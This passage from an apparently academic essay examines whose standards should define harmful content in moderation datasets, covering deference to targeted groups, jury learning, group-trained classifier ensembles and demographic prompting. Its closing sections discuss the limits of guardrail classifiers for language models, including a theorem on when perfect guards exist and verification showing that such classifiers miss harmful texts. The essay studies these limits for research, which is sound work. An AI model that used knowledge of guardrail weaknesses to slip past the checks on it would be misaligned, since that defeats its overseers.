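Independence would stop a developer from disqualifying Ben merely because he passed the parade comment. But Vavova points out that it also limits the grounds for treating someone as a peer. If two people disagree about the most basic moral questions and have to set those questions aside, they have little left to show that either is a reliable judge of morality. A developer therefore has no good reason to regard a thoroughgoing racist as a peer, and can go on believing that racist abuse is harmful. The racist could reason in the same way about the developer, so this argument won't persuade a neutral party to exclude either of them.

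Ignorance is easier to establish on independent grounds. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected posts containing slurs, and some of their annotators noticed that one anti-gay slur was also British slang for cigarettes. Someone who flagged a post about smoking as an attack on gay people would be wrong by almost any standard of harm. Developers can correct or exclude such labels without deciding whose standard is right.

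### Two reasons to defer to the people targeted

A developer could keep every rater and still give extra weight to the people a comment targets. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give two reasons for doing so. Members of the targeted group probably have the most relevant experience, and they are the most affected. The first reason is about what they know, and the second is closer to a claim that they have a right to a say.

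Standpoint theory supports the first reason. It originated in the Hegelian and Marxist traditions (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Standpoint Theory*). Wylie and Sismondo (2015), in *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, call its central claim an "inversion" because people whom others discount as knowers may understand social relations better. In an example from Toole's (2023) *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, a designer without disabilities who has to make a city block accessible probably knows less about what needs changing than people with disabilities do. They may have more evidence, and they may also have developed habits of attention that help them use it.

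People do not gain this knowledge automatically from their social position. Toole distinguishes the advantages of a social position from a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of how power shapes what people know. People achieve a standpoint through consciousness-raising, much as experts gain their expertise through training. Some members of a marginalised group never achieve one, although some outsiders do. Tilton (2024) argues in *That's Above My Paygrade* that denying that outsiders can achieve a standpoint gives socially dominant people an excuse for ignorance and silence.

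Outsiders who have not made the effort to learn about the people they are judging for may have only a vague idea of them. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that raters seemed to have different people in mind when they judged how harmful an image would be to others. The gap between their ratings of harm to themselves and harm to others was about three times as large for White raters as for Black raters.

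People can have a right to a say in a decision even if others know more about its effects. Patients, for example, can refuse a treatment that their doctors understand better than they do. Gay readers might likewise have a claim to influence what appears on their local news site, whether or not they can predict how it will affect them. Other people have claims too, including the commenter whose words a moderator removes, so this is a reason to give targets a say, but not necessarily the final decision.

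If knowledge is what matters, a sociologist who is not gay but has spent years studying why gay readers leave comment sections may deserve more weight than Eli in judging the parade comment. If Eli has a right to a say, the sociologist cannot exercise it for him. The two reasons also differ in what they imply Ana should believe. If Eli knows more than she does on this question, she should move towards his view. If he only has a right to a say, she can let his view prevail and still think he is wrong.

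Knowledge is also a better reason to defer on some questions than on others. Eli's experience is good evidence about whether gay readers will feel slighted or leave, but it is less clear that experience can settle whether a slight is a harm.

### Predicting the target group's ratings

Whichever reason a developer accepts, a panel of five people may include nobody from the group that a comment is about. Fleisig and colleagues tried to fill this gap with two models trained separately:

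1. One model reads a comment and names the groups that it might harm.
2. The software finds annotators who belong to those groups.
3. The other model predicts each of these annotators' ratings from the text, their demographic details and their answers to questions such as whether toxic comments are a problem.
4. The average of the predictions is an estimate of the group's view. If it differs from the majority's, a human moderator can look at the comment.

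They tested the models on comments from Kumar and colleagues' dataset, which people had rated from 0 to 4. A model given only the text was off by 0.76 points when predicting the target group's average rating, and the new system reduced this error to 0.59. For the ratings of individual members of the target group, the error fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

These gains are useful but are probably weaker evidence about groups than they seem. With five ratings per comment, the target group's average often comes from one or two people. The annotators' profiles may also have served to identify individuals, as Zhang and Çöltekin's may have, because over 91 per cent of them each matched only one person.

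The first model also makes mistakes. In a check of 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups for 58 and at least one right group for 81, so the system would consult the wrong people for about a fifth of comments. Some comments also target two groups at once. If someone writes that churches drive gay teenagers to despair, both churchgoers and gay readers could claim priority, and the method has no way to choose between them.

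### Disagreement and labour within target groups

Members of a targeted group often disagree with each other. Chance and colleagues asked Black, LGBTQ+ and women annotators whether a moderation system should report each of 100 posts as hate speech if its author belonged to the annotator's own group. The posts contained a slur that some members of that group have reclaimed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three slurs. When the annotators imagined that the author was an outsider, agreement on the anti-Black slur fell to −0.06, slightly worse than chance.

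Some of this disagreement comes from missing context. For example, two women gave opposite labels to a joke about "a lemonade moment" because only one thought it was about Beyoncé. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited through networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so it cannot show what Black or LGBTQ+ people in general think. But these annotators probably had more in common than randomly chosen members of their communities, which makes their disagreement more striking.

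Annotators can also agree about which content is worse while disagreeing about which content is harmful. In *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators with experience of disability ranked categories of harmful prompts in almost the same order, although one annotator's typical rating was 2 and another's was 4. When annotators labelled language models' replies as harmful or safe, they disagreed on 143 of 525. A fifth person settled these disputes, judging 57 replies harmful and 86 safe, so one person's judgement decided the label for more than a quarter of the replies.

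A developer who defers to "the community" therefore still has to choose whose view represents it. A majority vote within the group counts each member equally, but it can override dissenting members just as a general vote can. The developer could instead report how divided the group is. Fleisig and colleagues predict the spread of its members' ratings for this purpose, and suggest that comments that divide them may need particular care.

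Muhumuza and colleagues want annotators to come from the targeted communities. To limit the burden of reading abuse, they call for fair pay, clear warnings, freedom to decline and mental-health support. Chance and colleagues paid annotators $45 in gift cards, gave them about two weeks and encouraged breaks. Only 21 of the 54 people who volunteered finished. If the people most hurt by slurs were more likely to drop out, the remaining labels would understate how harmful the group finds the posts. In countries that persecute a minority, its members may not be able to identify themselves safely.

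Predicted ratings could reduce this burden, but a developer might then stop consulting real people. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using their model to find the comments where a community's own judgement would be most valuable.

### Experts and adopted rules

Written rules avoid some of these problems. Commenters can learn in advance what a site forbids, and people who disagree have something specific to challenge. Experts can apply the rules consistently, and may know things about the effects of abuse that raters and targets don't.

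But applying the rules' conception of harm consistently does not justify it. Expertise supports deference only on matters of knowledge. A psychologist may know better than Eli how insults affect people, but has no special right to decide what gay readers should put up with. Rules may not remove prejudice either. Sap and colleagues cite evidence of bias against African American English in datasets whose annotators had detailed definitions, and Cercas Curry and colleagues doubt that guidelines can make up for experience that annotators lack. Rules deserve more respect when both the people they protect and the people they restrict have helped write them.

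### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets users choose explicitly whose judgements count. They specify the make-up of a jury of, say, twelve people by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. A model trained on individual annotators' labels then predicts how each juror would rate a comment, and the jury's verdict is the average of these ratings. Since many different people could fit the description, the system draws 100 such juries and reports the median verdict.

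The jury's composition can affect whether a comment counts as toxic. Suppose LGBTQ+ jurors would rate the parade comment 1.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, everyone else would rate it 0.8 on average, and an average above 1 counts as toxic.

| LGBTQ+ jurors | Other jurors | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.86 | Not toxic |
| 3 | 9 | 0.98 | Not toxic |
| 4 | 8 | 1.03 | Toxic |
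| 6 | 6 | 1.15 | Toxic |

Replacing one juror between the second and third rows reverses the verdict, even though nobody changes their mind. To show users how much a decision depends on the jurors they choose, the system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, which Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury. If LGBTQ+ people instead gave the comment lower toxicity ratings than others did, as Suvarna and colleagues found for posts about LGBTQ+ people, giving them more seats would make a "toxic" verdict less likely.

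The model predicted individual ratings in Kumar and colleagues' data with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. The improvement was largest where the ordinary classifier's error was highest; for Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only annotators' group memberships had an error of 0.81, which is further evidence that group membership captures only part of a person's standard.

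Gordon and colleagues asked volunteer moderators from sites such as Reddit and Discord to compose juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data, and their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6 per cent of comments, mostly divisive ones. The moderators' choices probably account for only part of this difference, because the jury model also predicted the average ratings of ten-person panels more accurately than the classifier did (an error of 0.27 against 0.41). Its verdicts would therefore sometimes have differed from the classifier's even with juries that matched the original annotators. Comparing the moderators' juries with such juries would have isolated the effect of composition.

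Jury learning can put any of the four positions into practice. A jury that mirrors the population counts everyone equally, and one whose membership changes with the subject can give extra seats to whichever group a comment targets. A user can also fill the jury with experts or leave out people with racist beliefs, if the data record expertise and beliefs. The method doesn't determine which of these juries is preferable, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that choosing racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. They also worry that companies could blame the jury for unpopular decisions. They propose that companies remain accountable and publish the composition of their juries, so that people can object to it much as lawyers can object to the selection of jurors in court.

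## Ensembles of classifiers trained on different annotator groups

In jury learning, the user picks the jurors after the model has learned from individual annotators. A developer can instead build an ensemble by picking annotator groups beforehand, training a separate classifier on each group's labels, and combining the classifiers' outputs into one verdict. The advantage is that other groups cannot outvote a group's objections in the training data. But the ensemble can represent a group's standard only if that group's classifier has learned it, and the rule for combining outputs can still discard what the classifier has learned.

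### Building an ensemble

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the groups, either from annotators' backgrounds or from patterns in their labels.
2. Form each group's labels, usually by a majority vote among its members.
3. Train one classifier on each group's labels. All the groups should ideally have labelled the same comments, so that only the labels differ.
4. Run every classifier on each new comment and combine the outputs.

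The second step aggregates labels again, this time within each group. If two of three LGBTQ+ annotators find the parade comment harmless, the LGBTQ+ classifier learns to label it harmless, and the third annotator's objection is lost.

Suppose a developer has three classifiers, one trained on labels from LGBTQ+ annotators, one on labels from devout annotators and one on labels from everybody else. Each classifier flags a text when its score is above 0.5. The table gives invented scores from the three classifiers, in that order, and the verdicts that five rules for combining them would produce.

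| Text | Scores | Union | Majority | Unanimity | Weighted confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credible death threat | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| The parade comment | 0.90, 0.40, 0.30 | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| A joke about communion | 0.20, 0.95, 0.20 | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Swearing about traffic | 0.10, 0.60, 0.55 | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
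| A notice for a gay choir | 0.10, 0.10, 0.55 | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The union rule flags a comment if any classifier flags it, and the unanimity rule flags it only if all of them do. The weighted and highest-confidence rules use each classifier's confidence, which is the gap between its probabilities for "harmful" and "harmless". The weighted rule adds up the confidence for and against a flag and follows the larger total. For the parade comment, the first classifier has a confidence of 0.8 (0.90 − 0.10) in favour of a flag, and the other two have confidences of 0.2 and 0.4 against, so the comment is flagged by 0.8 to 0.6. This rule always gives the same result as averaging the three scores and flagging anything above 0.5. The highest-confidence rule follows only the most confident classifier.

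The third classifier wrongly flags the choir notice and may have learned to associate the word "gay" with abuse. Only the union rule repeats that mistake, because it flags anything that at least one classifier flags. It catches the joke about communion for the same reason.

### Six annotators and the Brexit tweets

Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) built an early ensemble of this kind in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*. They divided annotators into two groups, trained a classifier on each group's majority labels, and combined the two classifiers with the union rule, which they called "Inclusive". At first they knew nothing about the annotators' backgrounds, so they formed the groups from the labels. For *Whose Opinions Matter?* (2021), they recruited annotators whose backgrounds they knew.

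Three of these annotators were first- or second-generation immigrants or students from developing countries, all of Muslim background. The other three were researchers with a Western background and experience annotating language. After the same training, all six labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit from June 2016, selected with keywords related to immigration and Islam. The table shows their agreement as Fleiss's kappa.

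| Label | Migrant group | Western group | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Offensiveness | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Stereotype | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

For hate speech, every pair of annotators within a group agreed more (0.41 to 0.66) than any pair across the groups (0.20 to 0.28). This division is much clearer than the one between demographic groups in the larger datasets. It does not hold for stereotypes, because one Western researcher agreed more with each migrant than with either Western colleague.

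To find the tweets that divided the groups, Akhtar and colleagues used a polarisation index. It starts from a measure of agreement, the chi-squared statistic for an even split divided by the number of labels. With two possible labels, this simplifies to:

agreement = ((number of "yes" labels − number of "no" labels) ÷ number of labels)²

The paper's printed formula subtracts the chi-squared term from 1, but its worked examples do not, and the subtraction would give perfect agreement a score of 0. The index for a tweet is then:

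polarisation = average agreement within the groups × (1 − agreement among all annotators)

| Migrants who say "hateful" | Western annotators who say "hateful" | Agreement within each group | Agreement among all six | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 and 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 and 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.11 and 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
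| 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, a majority of each group calls the tweet hateful, yet one dissenter raises the index to 0.31. A positive average therefore doesn't prove that two groups disagree. A better check is whether other ways of grouping the same people give lower averages. Six people can form two groups of three in ten ways. For hate speech, the real grouping had an average index of 0.14, and the other nine had averages between 0.06 and 0.09. The real grouping also had the highest average for aggressiveness and offensiveness, but not for stereotypes.

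All the migrants labelled 62 tweets "hateful" that all the Western annotators labelled "not hateful", and the reverse never happened. The two groups were also unanimously opposed on whether 50 tweets were offensive, and the migrants were stricter on 49 of them. A lower threshold among the migrants could by itself produce this one-sided pattern. Disagreements about aggressiveness and stereotypes went in both directions (nine against three, and seven against five), but they involved so few tweets that annotation mistakes could account for some of them.

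A difference in threshold alone fits the tweets' content less well. The divisive tweets in the hate speech test set were often about a few subjects, such as a supposed Muslim invasion and the deportation of immigrants. When one tweet proposed deporting a British politician, Anna Soubry, two of the Western annotators called it hateful and none of the migrant annotators did.

With three people in each group, however, any two can determine the group's label. The groups also differed in more than background, since only the Western annotators are described as experienced. A third group of experienced annotators from migrant families would have helped to separate the effect of background from that of experience.

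### What the union rule added

The largest dataset from the earlier work contains 6,361 tweets labelled for sexism. Akhtar and colleagues report recall, the share of sexist tweets that a classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged tweets that are sexist. The last column of the table converts these into the number of false alarms for every 100 sexist tweets in the data.

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | False alarms |
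|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators' majority labels | 0.711 | 0.812 | 16 |
| Group 1 | 0.764 | 0.745 | 26 |
| Group 2 | 0.907 | 0.720 | 35 |
| Union of groups 1 and 2 | 0.939 | 0.665 | 47 |

Compared with ordinary training, the union caught about 23 more sexist tweets in every 100 and raised about 31 more false alarms. Most of the improvement came from group 2's classifier. Adding group 1's classifier caught another three sexist tweets and raised another twelve false alarms.

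The two groups also probably do not represent different standards of sexism. The researchers tried every division of the annotators and kept the one with the highest average polarisation. But agreement was 0.53 and 0.64 within the groups, compared with 0.58 for all the annotators, so on average annotators hardly agreed more within the groups than they did overall.

On the Brexit tweets the groups were real, but the union rule did even less. The test set for hate speech had 168 tweets, and only one combination of counts fits the published scores:

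| Classifier trained on | Tweets flagged | Hateful by the test labels | Not hateful by the test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six annotators | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Western group | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Migrant group | 42 | 17 | 25 |
| Union of the two groups | 43 | 17 | 26 |

The migrant classifier found 17 of the 18 hateful tweets, and the Western classifier added only one flag, which was wrong. The union rule can only add to what the strictest classifier flags, so it helps little when one group objects to nearly everything the other does. Across the paper's seven tasks, the union had the best F1 score in three (racism, homophobia and stereotypes), and one group's classifier had the best score in the other four.

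The 25 false alarms from the migrant classifier may not all be mistakes about what migrants find hateful, because the researchers tested every classifier against the same aggregated labels. The HateXplain experiment had the same problem. If a tweet needed four of the six votes to count as hateful, one that only the three migrants found hateful would count as harmless. Such tweets made up 5.5 per cent of the dataset, or about nine in a test set of this size. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating these classifiers on aggregated labels is unfair.

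### Testing classifiers on each group's own labels

A fairer test checks each classifier against labels from the group that trained it. Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, did this with Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. They compared two groups at a time, using only comments that at least six people from each group had labelled. They trained 20 classifiers for each group, each time choosing six annotators per comment at random, and tested them on both groups' labels. The table shows average F1 scores.

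| Classifiers trained on | Tested on the same group's labels | Tested on the other group's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| Over 30 | 0.870 | 0.858 |
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.861 |
| More than high school | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Men | 0.850 | 0.855 |
| Women | 0.859 | 0.846 |

On a test set with labels from both groups, the classifiers' scores differed significantly by first language, age and education, but not by gender. Al Kuwatly and colleagues interpret a significant difference as evidence that the groups hold different norms.

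The scores on each group's own labels don't support that interpretation well. If non-native speakers had a distinctive standard, classifiers trained on their labels should predict those labels best. But these classifiers scored 0.786 on non-native speakers' labels, while classifiers trained on native speakers' labels scored 0.818 on the same task. Similarly, classifiers trained on annotators over 30 were better than those trained on annotators under 30 at predicting the younger group's labels, and classifiers trained on less educated annotators were better at predicting the labels of more educated ones. Gender was the only trait for which each group's classifiers predicted their own group best, and the differences there were tiny.

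One group's labels apparently trained better classifiers for both groups. The classifiers trained on labels from native speakers and from less educated annotators also detected more attacks in every test set, which suggests that the classifiers differ in how readily they flag text rather than in what kinds of text they flag. A union of two such classifiers would flag mostly the same text as the more sensitive one alone, as it did with the Brexit tweets.

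### Weighting classifiers by confidence

An ensemble can give more weight to its more confident classifiers, rather than letting any single classifier flag a text, as the union rule does. Casola, Lo and colleagues (2023) tested this mainly on irony in *Confidence-based Ensembling of Perspective-aware Models*. They used 3,000 short online exchanges, labelled by 74 people from five countries, and trained 11 classifiers for groups defined by gender, generation and nationality. The table shows macro-F1 scores for the language model RoBERTa, measured against the majority labels.

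| Training and combination | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One classifier, majority labels | 0.649 |
| Random groups, weighted by confidence | 0.616 |
| Demographic groups, majority vote | 0.659 |
| Demographic groups, weighted by confidence | 0.664 |
| Groups formed from labels, weighted by confidence | 0.668 |

The random groups are a valuable control that most work on ensembles lacks. They were as large as the demographic groups but did clearly worse, so the demographic grouping seems to have helped. This may simply be because it covered the annotators more evenly. Everyone belonged to exactly one gender, one generation and one nationality, so the demographic groups included each annotator three times, while random draws could leave some people out and use others repeatedly.

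The last row fits earlier evidence that grouping annotators by their past labels works better than grouping them by demographics. Casola and colleagues grouped annotators who tended to agree into five clusters, none of which matched a gender, generation or nationality. These clusters did at least as well as the 11 demographic groups, although the difference is well within the variation between training runs.

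The results for hate speech were less encouraging. On a dataset of 39,565 texts and nearly 8,000 annotators, weighting by confidence raised the score from 0.796 to 0.802 for two language models and lowered it from 0.801 to 0.799 for a third. The researchers lacked the resources to train classifiers on random annotator groups for this dataset, so the small gains might be unrelated to demographics.

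Confidence is also a poor guide to how much a group cares. A classifier tends to be confident when its training labels are consistent and easy to predict, or because of how training went. *Calibration as a Proxy for Fairness and Efficiency* (Jesus, Dal Bianco and colleagues, 2025) used the same irony data to count how often each group's classifier supplied the verdict under the highest-confidence rule. The Irish classifier determined 48.9 per cent of cases and the one for Generation X 25.8 per cent. The classifiers for women, Indians, baby boomers and Generation Y determined none.

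They tried to correct this with calibration, which adjusts a classifier's scores on a separate set of examples so that, say, about 80 per cent of the texts it scores at 0.8 are ironic. Afterwards the Irish classifier's share fell to 26.9 per cent and the women's rose from zero to 5.6 per cent. But the Australian classifier's share rose from 3.6 to 17.9 per cent, and the British one's fell from 6.7 to 1.3 per cent. Jesus and colleagues had set target shares of 5.2 and 5.3 per cent for these two groups, based largely on how many texts each had labelled, so calibration moved both further from the target. An ensemble can include a classifier for every group and still give some of them no influence, as happened with the women's classifier before calibration.

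### Shared models and demographic prompts

Separate classifiers need enough labels from every group, but many datasets have only one or two labels per group for each comment. A mixture of experts shares some of the learning across groups. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives a text with embeddings for one annotator and for that annotator's demographic traits. A component called a gate then chooses two or three small networks, the experts, and combines their outputs to predict that person's rating.

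On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, this model had a lower error than its competitors in every demographic group. On the DICES chatbot conversations it did worse than an ordinary fine-tuned language model, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the weak influence of demographics on those ratings. The experts are not strictly group-trained classifiers, because the gate can send people from one group to several experts and people from several groups to the same one. The model also takes the annotator's identity as an input, and many annotators in the tests appeared in its training data, so it may have succeeded by learning individual habits. Xu, Theune and Braun (2024), in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, went further and trained a whole model for each of eight annotators of abusive conversations. This predicted the spread of their labels better than training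 on soft labels did.

Prompting takes even less work, since a developer can tell a language model to judge a comment as, say, a Black woman with a college degree, and repeat this for each group in the ensemble. There is only weak evidence that such prompts reproduce people's labels. According to Xu and colleagues, the language model fine-tuned for *Beyond Demographics* (2025) predicted individual ratings better than models that saw only the text, but the demographic descriptions contributed nothing to the improvement.

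In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found, across three datasets, that giving models an annotator's demographic profile barely changed how well they predicted individual labels. The average F1 score rose from 0.410 to 0.414 for prompted models and fell from 0.357 to 0.355 for models with further training. Estimates for groups and whole populations improved more. Prompted models' mean squared error in predicting the share of all annotators who would find a text offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.132.

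Wang and colleagues explain the contrast by separating group effects from individual variation, much as the earlier model of a rating does. If the individual parts of people's labels are independent and have variance σ², their average over *n* people has variance σ²/*n*. A slight demographic effect is therefore visible only in averages, because individual variation is large for one person but small when averaged over eighty.

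The explanation is sound, but part of the improvement could arise even if the profiles carried no information. A model without annotator profiles will tend to give the same yes-or-no answer for everybody, which amounts to predicting a share of 0 or 100 per cent. If 40 per cent of people find a text offensive, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is off by 40 points. If adding profiles changes a quarter of the answers to "yes", the error falls to 15 points, even if the answers change for the wrong people. Shuffling the profiles among annotators would show how much of the gain this accounts for.

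For an ensemble meant to protect minorities, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the ratings predicted by 23 language models with those of real annotators. Without a demographic profile, the models' predictions were closest to the ratings of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile tended to bring predictions closer to the real ratings for majority groups and further from them for minority groups, and this effect was strongest for ratings of offensiveness.

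In one example, a comment mocked men for making laws about women's bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, the largest Llama model in the study put 84 per cent of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the upper half of the scale. Four women are too few to show what women in general think of the comment. Still, the model predicted near agreement where these women were divided, and a union rule that relied on its prediction would have missed the woman who found the comment very offensive.

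### How over-flagging grows

How fast false alarms accumulate under the union rule depends on whether the classifiers make the same mistakes. If each of *k* classifiers wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless content and their mistakes are independent, the union wrongly flags:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With *f* at 5 per cent, the possibilities are as follows.

| Number of classifiers | Mistakes coincide | Mistakes are independent | Mistakes never overlap |
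|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 comments are harmful by every group's standard, and that each classifier catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 920. One classifier would catch 64 harmful comments and wrongly flag 46 harmless ones. Ten independent classifiers would together catch nearly all 80 but wrongly flag about 369, so more than four in five of the comments they flagged would be harmless.

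Real classifiers fall somewhere between the first two columns of mistakes. They usually start from the same language model and learn from the same comments, so they share many faults. In the Brexit test, the migrant classifier made two of the Western classifier's three false alarms. Shared mistakes keep the total down, but classifiers that agree about nearly everything add little to each other. Ideally, the classifiers would differ only where their groups differ. To find out whether they do, a developer has to check each classifier separately against new labels from its own group, because the overall rate of flagging can't show this.

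A developer can limit over-flagging by making each classifier more cautious, but each will then miss more of what its own group finds harmful. For the union of ten independent classifiers to wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of harmless content, each may wrongly flag only about 0.5 per cent. The developer can instead require two flags rather than one, which cuts the rate for ten independent classifiers from 40 to under 9 per cent. But this lets through comments to which only one group objects, which the union rule was meant to catch.

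*Crossmod* (2019) describes a tool for Reddit moderators that combines classifiers trained on past moderation decisions in many subreddits, as Reddit calls its communities. In a trial on two large subreddits, the system was 86 per cent accurate, and the subreddits' moderators said they would remove 95.3 per cent of the comments it flagged. Each classifier represents a community with working rules rather than a demographic group, so it is more likely to reflect a shared standard than a classifier trained on labels from three volunteers. The rules also cover matters other than harm, such as staying on topic.

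*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) looked for norms that hold across most of the site. It considered only removed comments that would break the norms of at least 85 of 100 subreddits, and sorted them into eight kinds of violation. If a hundred classifiers each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless comments, independently of one another, a harmless comment would almost never reach this threshold, but the union rule would flag over 99 per cent of them. The threshold also excludes any standard that fewer than 85 of the subreddits share, so the parade comment would not count as a violation if only the subreddits for gay users would remove it.

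## Whether classifiers trained on groups can serve as definitions of harm

A moderator can use an ensemble of group-trained classifiers without accepting that everything it flags is harmful. If a classifier that associates the word "gay" with abuse flags a notice for a gay choir, the moderator can call that a mistake and publish the notice. But if the classifier's outputs define harm, the notice is harmful because the classifier flagged it, and a moderator or choir member who disagrees is wrong by definition.

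To be a plausible candidate definition, a classifier should pass five tests:

1. It decides new cases, including cases unlike any that the group labelled.
2. It follows the group's standard and not accidental features of the labels.
3. People can inspect the reasons for its verdicts.
4. It keeps working when someone optimises a system against it, for example by training a chatbot to get low scores from it.
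5. People can revise it.

### Deciding every case

Classifiers easily pass the test of deciding new cases, because they give a score to any text. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) help show that passing this test proves little. They call a policy decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a given text breaks the policy. They prove that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted if and only if the policy is decidable.

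If the algorithm exists, a guard can run it and block every text it identifies as forbidden. Conversely, suppose that a perfect guard exists. We can then test whether a text is forbidden by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it and checking whether the guard blocks it, and this procedure is the algorithm. Some policies have no such algorithm, including a ban on all programs that would do something harmful when run. Any guard that blocks everything such a policy forbids must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

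A classifier is an algorithm that always finishes, so defining harm by its outputs makes the policy decidable. It also makes enforcement perfect, because the classifier blocks exactly what it labels harmful. But this replaces the hard question of what is harmful with the easy question of what a piece of software outputs. Amer and colleagues stress that exact enforcement doesn't show that a policy captures safety. Their theorem isn't an argument against using imperfect classifiers either, since it sets no minimum error rate in ordinary use.

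### Two classifiers that fit the same labels

Suppose LGBTQ+ annotators label four comments about the Pride march, and a classifier can detect two features: the phrase "you people" and contempt for gay people. The last two comments in the table are new, and their labels are the ones the group would give them.

| Comment | "You people" | Contempt | Group's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| You people make me sick | Yes | Yes | Harmful |
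| You people don't belong here | Yes | Yes | Harmful |
| Good luck with the march | No | No | Harmless |
| What time does it start? | No | No | Harmless |
| *New:* You people throw the best parties | Yes | No | Harmless |
| *New:* Keep that lot off our streets | No | Yes | Harmful |

A simple classifier gives each feature a weight and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = w₁ × phrase + w₂ × contempt − 2

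Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. One classifier gives the phrase a weight of 4 and contempt a weight of 0, and another does the reverse. Both score the harmful training comments 0.88 and the harmless ones 0.12. They classify the new comments in opposite ways, and the classifier that relies on the phrase misclassifies both comments.

Every other pair of weights that adds up to 4 fits the training labels equally well. A thousand more comments in which the phrase and the contempt always occur together would not narrow the choice. Yue found that a language model flagged more harmless comments when they contained "you", which suggests that the problem also occurs in practice.

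*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, describes a similar difficulty in learning from data what people want. Most kinds of data fit several accounts of a person's preferences, and some of this ambiguity would remain even with infinite data. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests having AI systems generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. This kind of search could find the comment about parties, and the group's answer would eliminate one of the two classifiers. But it would not rule out a third classifier that fits all the labels so far and fails on other comments.

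### Formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers

Developers usually check classifiers by looking for inputs that fool them, which cannot show that no such inputs remain. For *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for a proof instead. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each as follows:

1. Run 10,000 harmful texts from the ToxiGen collection through the classifier, and record the list of numbers that represents each text just before the final layer.
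2. Treat each list as a point and draw a box around all the points, or several boxes around clusters of them.
3. Find the lowest score that the final layer would give to any point in a box.
4. If even that score is above the threshold, the classifier provably flags everything in the box.

The third step is easy because the final layer works like the formula above, with more features. The lowest score is always at a corner of the box, and we can find it with a single sum. Suppose there are two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, and the box runs from 1 to 3 for the first and from 0 to 4 for the second. At the centre, z is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2, so the score is 0.88. At the lowest-scoring corner, z is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, so the score is only 0.12, which means a classifier can flag the middle of a region and miss its edge.

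All three classifiers failed with every arrangement of boxes. A corner of a box may not correspond to any text that a person could write, but Kezins and colleagues also found that some of the 10,000 harmful texts had scores between 0.002 and 0.070. The misses are therefore real, but the proof adds less than it seems to, because any box that contains a missed text must fail. Some of the misses may also reflect a difference in standards, since the classifiers learned from a separate dataset, Aegis 2.0, in which "harmful" may not mean the same thing.

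A less demanding version of the test replaces the boxes with a statistical model of where harmful texts lie and calculates the probability that the classifier would flag a point drawn from it. This probability was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised the probability to 100 per cent, but by the paper's precision figures, BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts, up from 6.

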